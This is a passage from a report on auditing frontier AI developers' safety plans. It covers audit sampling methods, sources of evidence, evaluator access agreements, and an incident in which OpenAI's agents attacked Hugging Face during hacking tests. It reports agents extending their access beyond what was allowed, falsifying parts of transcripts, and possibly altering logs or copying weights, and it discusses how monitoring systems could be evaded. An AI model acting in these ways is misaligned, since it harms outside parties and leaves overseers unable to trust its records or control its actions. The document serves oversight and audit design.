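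Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July gave OpenAI another chance to discover its own role in the attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to the 16th.) On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among the files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them in its own response, which is how the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face therefore learned who had attacked it nine days after the compromise began. A plan could have shortened this delay by requiring a developer that runs hacking tests to search its own logs whenever someone reports an attack by unidentified AI agents. Once OpenAI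 knew, it informed Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after.

An auditor who checks a duty roster should start with weekends. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on one. Intruders also spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day. The 19 July alert came at about five on Sunday morning in San Francisco, and responders began to stop the tests five and a half hours later. During that time, agents were extending their access within OpenAI's systems. The new 30-minute rule would have required a much earlier pause if it had covered that alert. But OpenAI describes the rule in connection with the monitors that read models' reasoning, and the alert came from a conventional security tool, so an auditor should ask whether the same limit applies to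 both.

The checkpoint turned up on 29 July, six days after OpenAI had reported the whole family of research models shut down. This is a small detail, but it directly tests the inventory of weights. Nothing suggests that this copy did any harm, but a forgotten copy could matter a great deal if the model were trying to keep running or if someone had stolen the weights.

OpenAI did better on lessons learned than most plans would require. It published a detailed account 37 days after it had identified its role, and it let outside researchers read more than a thousand transcripts. It also identified causes that an auditor can follow up. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, so an auditor could check whether OpenAI has removed unsolvable tasks from its other tests. The METR and OpenAI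 reports are harder to reconcile on how reliable the records are. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, and an auditor would need to establish which ones before relying on either.

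The explanation for why staff let the June test continue comes mostly from OpenAI itself, because METR's report is about the agents. An auditor at another developer could still use that decision as an exercise by changing the names and dates, giving the June alert to the people on call, and seeing whether their own plan leads them to stop the test.

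## Deciding which developers and which records to sample

A regulator may have to choose which developers' plans to review, and the reviewer then has to choose which incidents, model releases and controls to examine at each developer. Illinois law makes the first choice unnecessary for its audit, because every large frontier developer must have one each year. The European Commission does choose which developers to examine, and a state attorney general would also have to choose if they received a dozen audit reports but had only enough staff to check three closely. The second choice comes up almost everywhere, because a large developer probably generates more alerts, tests and approvals than an auditor could read.

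Financial regulators also have to choose which firms and which records to inspect. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects all the firms that audit public companies, but only a sample of their work. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, it inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 companies, and generally at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors review only some of each firm's audits, and only some areas of those audits.

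### Four ways to choose

A reviewer can use any of these methods for developers or for records.

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Any fault the reviewer can recognize, wherever it is | Faults that take longer to find than the reviewer can spend on each item | All of them expect a review, but they may also expect a shallow one |
| Random sample | Faults nobody suspected, and roughly how common they are | Rare faults, if the sample is small | Nobody can count on being left out |
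| Risk-based sample | Faults in the places where the reviewer expects them | Faults in places the reviewer thinks are safe | Strong pressure on those who fit the criteria, little on the rest |
| Review triggered by an incident | Causes of a failure that has come to light | Failures that nobody noticed or disclosed | A reason to prevent incidents, and also a reason to hide them |

The rule for auditing American chemical plants is a useful model because it also concerns plans that companies write about their own dangers. Under *§ 68.220 Audits* in the eCFR, the online federal regulations, the responsible agency periodically audits plants' risk management plans for adequacy. It can select a plant for its accident record, the substances it holds, the hazards identified in its plan or how close it is to the public. It can also select plants under "a plan providing for neutral, random oversight".

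The rule also lets the regulator select a plant for audit because of past accidents at other plants in the same industry. An AI regulator with that power could have responded to the July attack on Hugging Face by checking how every other developer isolates its hacking tests. The rule exempts plants ranked highly in a voluntary safety programme from random audits, but not from audits prompted by their own accidents. A similar exemption for AI developers would reward good practice, but if a developer's ranking was wrong, the regulator might not find out until after an incident.

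Triggered reviews tend to come late. The warning signs at OpenAI in May and June 2026 were internal, so an outside reviewer waiting for a public trigger would not have started until Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. An auditor sampling June's security alerts at random might have found the one that staff decided not to act on, though the odds would have depended on the number of alerts.

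Risk-based selection depends on the reviewer judging correctly where the risk is. According to the *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body for auditors, PCAOB inspectors consider a firm's mix of clients, its earlier inspection results and the record of the partners in charge. The guide adds that the board intended to make more selections at random, partly to learn more about audit quality and partly to be less predictable. The PCAOB's 2026 inspection procedures describe using both methods and give the inspected firm no opportunity to influence the choice.

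Random selection also lets a reviewer generalize from the sample. If a regulator picks the three developers it trusts least and finds faults in all three, it has learned little about the others. The Center for Audit Quality similarly says that PCAOB inspection results may not represent a firm's audits overall. A regulator with time for three deep reviews could choose one developer by risk and the other two at random, as long as it reported the results separately.

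### The chance of catching at least one fault

Suppose a reviewer draws n items at random, without repeats, from a list of N items of which K are faulty. The chance of drawing at least one faulty item is given by the hypergeometric formula:

P(at least one) = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain only sound items, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one faulty item.

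If 3 of 10 developers have deficient plans and a regulator draws 3 developers at random, 35 of the 120 possible draws miss all the deficient plans. The chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 35/120, or 71 percent. This is the chance of learning that something is wrong somewhere in the industry. The regulator has only a 30 percent chance of drawing any particular developer. In just over half of all draws, it would pick exactly one deficient plan and leave the other two in use. It would pick all three in only one draw out of 120.

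Drawing six developers would raise the chance of picking at least one deficient plan to 97 percent. But if only one of the ten plans is deficient, six draws give a 60 percent chance of including it, and the regulator has to review all ten to be 95 percent sure. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), an older British edition of the international standard on audit sampling, notes that sampling small populations may be less efficient than other ways of getting evidence. The developers with published frameworks are a small population. If the regulator has enough staff to review all of them more than superficially, it has little reason to sample.

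Repeating the draw each year reaches more developers, but slowly. If three of ten developers are drawn each year, a developer has a 34 percent chance of not being picked in three years and a 17 percent chance of not being picked in five. The regulator could instead rotate through the list and cover every developer within four years. Under a strict rotation, though, a developer reviewed in the first year would know it wouldn't be reviewed again for the next few. Keeping every developer in the draw after its turn would solve this problem, but would mean some repeat reviews.

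The same formula works for records. Suppose a developer has 200 incident records and staff mishandled 10 of the incidents. An auditor who draws 30 records has an 81 percent chance of including at least one of the 10, and needs 51 records for a 95 percent chance.

For very long lists, the size of the list hardly matters. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors regularly ask an AI developer's staff to explain pieces of research without help from AI, to check that people still understand work that AI largely did. They calculate how many of these audits it would take to find at least one failure:

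| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures assume that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits per quarter modest for detecting a widespread loss of understanding. They expect auditors to rely more on signs of risk when failure rates are lower.

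If an auditor reads a fixed percentage of the records, a common shortcut, the chance of finding a mishandled incident depends on how many records there are. When 5 percent of incidents were mishandled, reading 10 percent of 200 records gives a 66 percent chance of finding at least one, while reading 10 percent of 2,000 makes it almost certain. The auditor should base the sample size on what fault rate would matter and what chance of missing it the report's reader could accept.

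### A few deep reviews or many shallow ones

The formula assumes that a reviewer who draws a faulty item recognizes the fault. Financial auditors call the possibility of missing it "nonsampling risk." The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, notes that this risk remains even when the auditor examines every item.

Suppose, for illustration, that a deep review catches a deficient plan 90 percent of the time and a shallow review catches one 40 percent of the time. A regulator that reviews 30 percent of developers in depth then has a 27 percent chance of catching any given deficient plan (0.3 × 0.9). If it reviews all developers shallowly, the chance is 40 percent.

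The ranking reverses if the regulator can review more than 44 percent of developers in depth, because 0.44 × 0.9 is about 0.4. With ten developers, it would take five deep reviews to beat the shallow census, since five give a 45 percent chance and four give only 36 percent. The ranking also reverses if the shallow review finds fewer than 27 percent of deficient plans, which could easily happen when the fault is in the developer's practice. A quick reading shows whether a plan names someone with authority to stop a model, but it would almost never reveal that this person lacks the technical permissions to do it.

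The shallow census is also more likely to catch at least one of three deficient plans among ten (78 percent versus 65 percent), if the reviewer's misses are independent. They may well not be. If all three plans share a subtle weakness, a reviewer who overlooks it once will probably overlook it every time. A sensible compromise is to review every plan briefly and a few in depth, choosing some of those few based on the brief reviews and others at random.

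These probabilities also affect deterrence. Under the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation, a developer with a 27 percent chance of being caught faces an expected fine of at most $270,000, and one with a 40 percent chance faces at most $400,000. Both amounts are probably small compared with the cost of delaying a major launch. Changing the sampling method will therefore add little deterrence unless a bad finding also has other consequences, such as publicity or a forced pause.

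### Designing the sample inside one developer

The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, lets financial auditors examine every item, select specific items or take a sample, and they can combine these methods in a single audit. Examining every item may be appropriate when the items are few and large, when there is a significant risk and the other methods would not provide enough evidence, or when software can check every item.

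*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* lists many kinds of records that an auditor could use, including incident reports, minutes of board discussions about risk, and logs of how people use a model. One of the checks in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) is whether the version of a model that passed its safety tests is the version the company released. Software can make that comparison for every release, so there is no need to sample. An auditor might divide up the work like this:

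| What to examine | How to choose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents, frontier model releases, and decisions to overrule safety staff | All | There are few, and any one of them could matter a great deal |
| Match between tested and released versions | All, with software | Each extra check costs little |
| Alerts that staff closed as harmless | Random sample | There are many, and the errors could be anywhere |
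| Alerts that staff closed unusually fast, and tests finished just before a launch | Specific picks | These are more likely to contain faults |
| Authority to stop a system | Live drill, observation and interviews | It may leave no record until somebody uses it |

The last row follows a point in AS 2315, that sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence.

Before sampling records, the auditor has to decide what counts as one item. A developer might file a long incident as one record or as twenty alerts, and the choice can change the error rate. Bodkin and colleagues define their unit by its purpose and effect, so a piece of research counts once even if it involved hundreds of AI agents. An incident auditor could similarly count alerts with the same cause as one item.

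The auditor also has to define an error before reading any records. For an alert, an error might mean that staff neither paused the activity within the time the plan allows nor recorded a reason for letting it continue. The PCAOB treats two controls as a single procedure if they reduce a risk only in combination. An auditor who scored detection and escalation separately for OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 could have recorded one success and one failure, although the overall response failed.

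The auditor next sets the tolerable rate, the highest error rate they would accept without changing their conclusion about the control. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor with a tolerable rate of 5 percent who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. The arithmetic supports this, because a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 4.6 percent of the time if the true rate were exactly 5 percent. An auditor who finds two or more errors may conclude that the risk is too high. The example does not cover a single error, but at a true rate of 5 percent, a sample of 60 would contain one error or none about 19 percent of the time, so an auditor who wanted 95 percent confidence would need to read more records.

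Every item on the list should have a chance of being selected, and the list should ideally cover the whole period under audit. An auditor can still focus on riskier items by dividing the list into groups, or strata, and drawing from each. Suppose 60 of the 200 incident records come from weekends, when a developer may have fewer experienced staff on duty, and the auditor draws 15 weekend records and 15 weekday ones. If all 10 mishandled incidents happened at weekends, the chance of catching at least one is 96 percent, compared with 81 percent for a simple random sample of 30. If they all happened on weekdays, the chance drops to 69 percent. Stratifying this way therefore helps only if the auditor is right about weekends, though an auditor who is wrong still has a fair chance of finding out.

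The developer should not be able to predict the selection. An older PCAOB standard suggests varying the timing of tests, carrying some out unannounced, and including items that the auditor's usual criteria would exclude. Bodkin and colleagues propose that staff learn their work has been picked only when auditors arrange a meeting, which should follow too soon for staff to learn what they hadn't already understood. Auditors may drop some picks after a first look, but not those drawn at random or chosen to cover each part of the organization. Dropping random picks that looked unproblematic would make the remaining sample unrepresentative.

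### What an error in the sample means

If an auditor finds an error in a random sample, there are probably more in the records nobody read. For financial amounts, the PCAOB requires auditors to project the error onto the population. An auditor who reads 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000 could project an overstatement of $60,000, since the sample is a twentieth of the population. If the auditor used strata, each needs its own projection. For controls, the error rate in a random sample is the best estimate of the rate for the whole list. Errors in items the auditor chose deliberately count as known errors, but the auditor cannot project them onto the rest.

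An estimate from a small sample can be very imprecise. If an auditor draws a simple random sample of 30 from 200 incident records and finds that 2 were mishandled, the best estimate for all 200 is about 13, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to about 41. A report that gave only the estimate would make the result seem much more exact than it is.

*International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), the External Reporting Board's local edition of the international standard, requires auditors to count a missing record as an error if they have no suitable alternative test. A developer therefore cannot improve its results by losing the log of a badly handled incident.

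A developer may also say that a failure was a one-off. Under the same standard, an auditor can treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and must do extra work to be highly certain that it does not represent the rest of the records. For example, if the on-call engineer ignored an alert because of an unusual software fault, the auditor would need evidence that the fault affected no other alerts.

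When several errors have something in common, the XRB suggests testing every item that shares that feature. Two mishandled incidents from Sunday nights would be a good reason to read all the Sunday-night records. The cause of an error also matters. Staff who misread an instruction may need training, but if someone backdated an approval, the auditor has reason to doubt other records from the same source, even if that is the only error in the sample.

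### Limits of sampling

These calculations hold only if the list is complete. An auditor cannot find an incident that staff never recorded, even by reading all 200 records. The developer usually produces the list, and could leave items out by mistake or on purpose. The PCAOB requires auditors who rely on information from a company to test that information's accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them. The auditor should also get the full list before revealing how they will draw the sample, and then draw it without the developer's help.

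One remedy is to sample from a different source where the missing items would appear. A financial auditor looking for unrecorded sales can start with shipping documents and check whether each shipment has a matching sale. An AI auditor could start with raw security alerts, calls to on-call staff or complaints from outsiders, and check whether each serious one led to an incident record. A sample of agent transcripts might have found the message board that OpenAI's agents used before the July attack, which a sample of the company's incident records could well have missed. The auditor still needs access to records that the developer has not filtered.

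A sample can also leave out whole systems. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit covers a developer's most visible or best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere, such as an internal research model or a preview for business partners. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Even at the second level, which involves months of work and staff interviews, they expect an audit to miss problems in systems it did not sample. For example, a sample of OpenAI's public releases could not have included the research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

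Faults also cluster, because one tired team or one broken script can mishandle many incidents in a row. Clustering does not affect the formula as long as the auditor draws individual records from the whole list, but it can greatly reduce the chance of finding a fault if the auditor saves time by reading whole weeks. Suppose the 200 records cover 20 weeks, with 10 in each, and all 10 mishandled incidents happened in the same week. An auditor who reads three randomly chosen weeks has a 15 percent chance of finding a fault, compared with 81 percent for the same number of records drawn individually. Reading several pieces of work by the same team carries a similar risk.

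The most serious limit of sampling is that it can easily miss a rare fault with catastrophic consequences. A tolerable error rate makes sense for invoices, where each mistake usually does limited harm and the total is what matters. If a developer has 10,000 alerts and staff mishandled only the one that showed a model copying its own weights to an outside server, a sample of 60 has a 0.6 percent chance of including it. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to read 9,500. A clean sample of 60 supports the claim that staff mishandle fewer than about 5 percent of alerts, but that could still mean almost 500 mishandled alerts, including the one about the copied weights.

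AS 2315 allows for such cases by directing auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk. This is harder to apply to AI incidents, because the auditor may not be able to tell which alerts are dangerous without reading them. Software could screen all the alerts for signs such as an unfamiliar outside address, and the auditor could then read every flagged alert and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would give some indication of how often the software misses a dangerous alert, but it would probably be too small to show that the software never misses the worst case. For that risk, it may be more useful to simulate a theft of weights and see whether the staff on duty stop it.

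## Getting evidence beyond the developer's own account

The developer supplies most of the records in any sample, and many of the people who wrote them have an interest in the audit's result. Auditors can seldom do without these records, but they can compare records that different people or systems made for different purposes, test some things directly, and ask people outside the company. How much of this they can do depends on the access the developer grants, which developers, evaluators and former employees publicly disputed in autumn 2026.

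### Four kinds of evidence for one promise

Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer can use into four kinds. Structural information describes how a company intends to govern itself, and procedural information describes how it carries out its policies. Operational information shows what staff do day to day, and technical information comes from the models and the systems that run them. The table applies this scheme to the hypothetical promise of a four-hour rollback ordered by the head of safety. The confidentiality ratings follow Homewood and colleagues, and the examples are illustrative.

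| Kind | Evidence about the rollback promise | Confidentiality | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | An organization chart showing the head of safety and deputies; board minutes giving them the authority | Low to medium | Whether anyone has used the authority |
| Procedural | The written rollback procedure; an internal report on the last rollback | Low | Whether staff follow the procedure and whether the report is accurate |
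| Operational | Interviews with on-call engineers; the messages they sent during the last rollback | Medium for interviews, high for messages | Whether the systems did what staff believed |
| Technical | System logs of which version served users and when; a timed run-through | High | Why people acted when they did |

Suppose the internal report says the last rollback took three hours and ten minutes, comfortably within the limit. The system logs show that the earlier version was serving all users by 06:40, but the engineers' messages show that the head of safety asked for the rollback at 01:10, so it took five and a half hours. The report's figure is measured from 03:30, when the chief executive approved the request. The developer therefore missed its limit, and the head of safety waited for an approval that, according to the board minutes, was not required. No single record would have revealed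 either fault. An interview might explain the wait, for instance if the last person to act without asking had got into trouble.

Agreement between two records is weak evidence if one copies the other. A board slide that repeats the internal report's figure adds no evidence. The auditor should ask who made each record, when, and who could have changed it afterwards. Logs are usually good evidence because software writes them as events happen, but at an AI developer, the model under review might alter them. In an October 2026 post in its *Updates* on AI systems that cover up evidence of misbehaviour, METR argues that companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. If the model could write to a log, the auditor needs a copy that the model could not reach.

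Some of the most useful and least sensitive evidence comes from inquiries with outside parties, which Homewood and colleagues give a low confidentiality rating. A large customer may be able to tell from its own records when the model it uses changed version, and an authority can confirm when it received an incident report. The developer cannot edit either answer, although the auditor may need its permission to contact customers.

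For a minimal review, Homewood and colleagues suggest using only structural sources. This costs little and keeps reviewers away from sensitive systems, but they acknowledge that it gives limited assurance of compliance. Such a review could establish only that someone has the authority, on paper, to order a rollback. They also class signed statements from management as structural. These are still self-reports, useful mainly because the signatory has to answer for them if they are false.

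### When to rely on the developer's internal audit

Internal auditors may already have tested the rollback procedure, and repeating all their work would waste money. The PCAOB's rules for financial audits let an outside auditor use internal auditors' work after assessing their competence and objectivity, and require the outside auditor to test some of it. The same approach would suit audits of AI developers. The internal auditors should understand the systems they examined, report to the board rather than to the people who run launches, and have kept working papers that others can follow. The outside auditor can then repeat a few of their tests, including tests of items they passed. If the results differ without a good explanation, the outside auditor should stop relying on that work.

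Relying on a developer's internal auditors makes most sense for routine facts, such as whether every release has an approval record, and much less sense where the answer takes judgment or one mistake could be catastrophic. Internal auditors whose pay and promotion depend on the chief executive are badly placed to decide whether the head of safety could overrule the chief executive. Many developers may have little internal audit work to rely on anyway, since so many of the published frameworks scored zero for it.

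Homewood and colleagues suggest that a developer could carry out an internal compliance review and fix the problems before the outside auditor arrives. This is sensible for safety, but it can hide breaches from earlier in the audit period, such as a safeguard that was missing from January until staff installed it in June. The auditor should therefore ask for the internal review's original findings and the date of each repair.

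### Confirming an assessment and repeating it by other methods

An auditor can confirm a developer's assessment by checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion, or repeat the assessment by other methods to gather new evidence on the same question. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety, which could cover both approaches. An audit report should state which one the auditor used, because they detect different errors.

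Suppose a developer reports that testers got usable help with a pathogen in 1 of 200 attempts. The auditor would confirm this by counting the attempts in the logs, regrading some of the answers and checking that staff tested the version they released. To repeat the assessment, the auditor would have different testers devise their own attacks. If these testers succeeded in 10 of 200 attempts, the developer could have reported its result honestly and still have much weaker safeguards than it believed. Rerunning the developer's 200 prompts would be unlikely to reveal this.

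Trying to confirm a developer's account can still produce a critical finding. In May 2026, METR published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued in that section that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The finding is about the strength of Anthropic's argument and does not mean that METR found the risk to be high.

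Reviewers often need private material even to confirm an argument. In 2025, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report using existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to indicate which conclusions relied on this non-public evidence, so readers could see where they had to trust METR.

METR has also gathered its own evidence. In a project it reported in March 2026, a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This kind of work costs more and needs deeper access, and the reviewer's tests can have faults too. Confirmation will often be enough for a compliance review, because the question is whether the developer ran a test before a release. If the developer promised a particular result, or if an adequacy review depends on that result, the auditor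 should try to repeat the most important tests.

### What developers have good reason to protect

Giving reviewers sensitive information can lead to the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and a description of unrepaired security holes could help a thief reach those weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's stored banking data. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but reviewers who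 hold secrets from several developers will be attractive targets.

Developers also feared that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Some of what a developer regards as a trade secret may be needed to judge a model's risk. A training method, for example, might be commercially valuable and also explain why a model hides its mistakes.

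Redacting the auditor's evidence does more damage than redacting the published report. If the developer removes the names and times from an incident record, the auditor may be unable to check whether the right person acted in time. It is usually better to let the auditor read the full record under secure conditions and negotiate afterwards about what to publish. If the developer still withholds something, the auditor should list it, record the reason, and state which conclusions it affects.

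A reading room on the developer's premises solves much of the security problem, if the auditor has enough time and can search the records. Illinois law lets the developer require this arrangement and restrict copying. One way to work within these limits is to keep the auditor's notes in a locked store or on a company device that nobody on the audited team can open, with a guaranteed right to return to them. The auditor can leave with an index of the documents and a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change without disclosing the contents.

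OpenAI used strict controls when the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined its internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organization sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Both researchers were accompanied on site and used devices that OpenAI provided and that never left the premises. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

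There was a good case for secrecy here, because a detailed account of vulnerabilities in a monitoring system could help someone evade it. That case weakens once the vulnerabilities are patched, and OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified this. A contract could therefore make such redactions expire after a fixed period. The ban on disclosing that text was redacted is harder to defend, since a reader could learn that a passage was missing without learning anything about the vulnerability.

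Limited time can hinder an audit as much as limited access. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at first had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI.) They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An auditor should estimate how long the material will take to read before accepting a schedule.

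To guard against leaks by reviewers, Homewood and colleagues recommend vetting them, giving each one access only to what their task requires, and logging which files they open. These measures can also show the people under review what the auditor is looking into. If a team's head can see that the auditor has opened the same incident file six times, they will know what to prepare for. The developer should give the log to a security officer who is not involved in the matters under review, and an escort should not sit in on interviews.

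### Staff who are afraid to speak

Employees often know where the developer departs from its plan, and Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers things they have not told senior managers. But they may also stay silent because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain financially from a launch. Some may not know what their confidentiality agreements allow. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous reporting, whistleblower protection and a clear explanation of what staff may share.

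Anonymity offers an interviewee little protection if only three people could have known the fact they disclosed. In that case the auditor can treat the interview as a lead, find a log or message that shows the same thing, and cite only that. The auditor should request a wide enough range of records that the request does not identify the source.

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

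Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

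OpenAI rejects these accounts. In a 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said it had also found a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. An earlier statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, referred to mishandling information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI declined to discuss the cases further because it generally keeps employment matters private.

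The public statements do not show who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who discloses secrets without permission, even to a safety organization. But employees who cannot tell what their colleagues did wrong may tell an auditor nothing, whatever the company intended. Before the first interview, an auditor should get a written statement of what staff may disclose and a promise that the developer will not punish them for disclosing it. The contract could also require the developer to tell the auditor if it disciplines anyone who gave evidence, and to share its reasons.

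### The access agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had announced a similar plan. Two people familiar with the negotiations over access told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, but normally redacted confidential information.

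According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays the Reuters reporting, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data, though the researchers said the main findings stayed the same. A developer could use such changes to soften a report considerably without altering any finding.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic encourages its staff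 to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, was still at an early stage.

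OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. The table compares them with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Subject | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings without approval, with narrow redactions it can dispute publicly |
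| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour; approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
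| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents; approved researchers | Findings, but no results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with few details | Lessons and findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

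Apollo's terms are among the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates security risks or would expose intellectual property, but that it agreed not to conceal data merely because they are unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions. A reader could therefore learn what Apollo concluded but not see the evidence for it.

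Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo also cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, and a careful auditor would look for confirmation anyway. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if no other record of it exists.

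Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee with a complaint about a manager would therefore have little reason to approach them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

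That defence is reasonable for a narrow technical question, since an assessor looking for deception in a training run may learn more from checkpoints than from office conversations, but it does not show that the access is employee-like. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to the promised access. The company compared them to stationing examiners inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

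### Which arrangements examine plans

Most of the OpenAI work examines models and the safeguards around them. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI could get a clean result from METR even if it had skipped an approval its framework required.

Transluce comes somewhat closer to auditing the plans because it examines the developer's tests. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results inform release decisions. That information would help a compliance reviewer.

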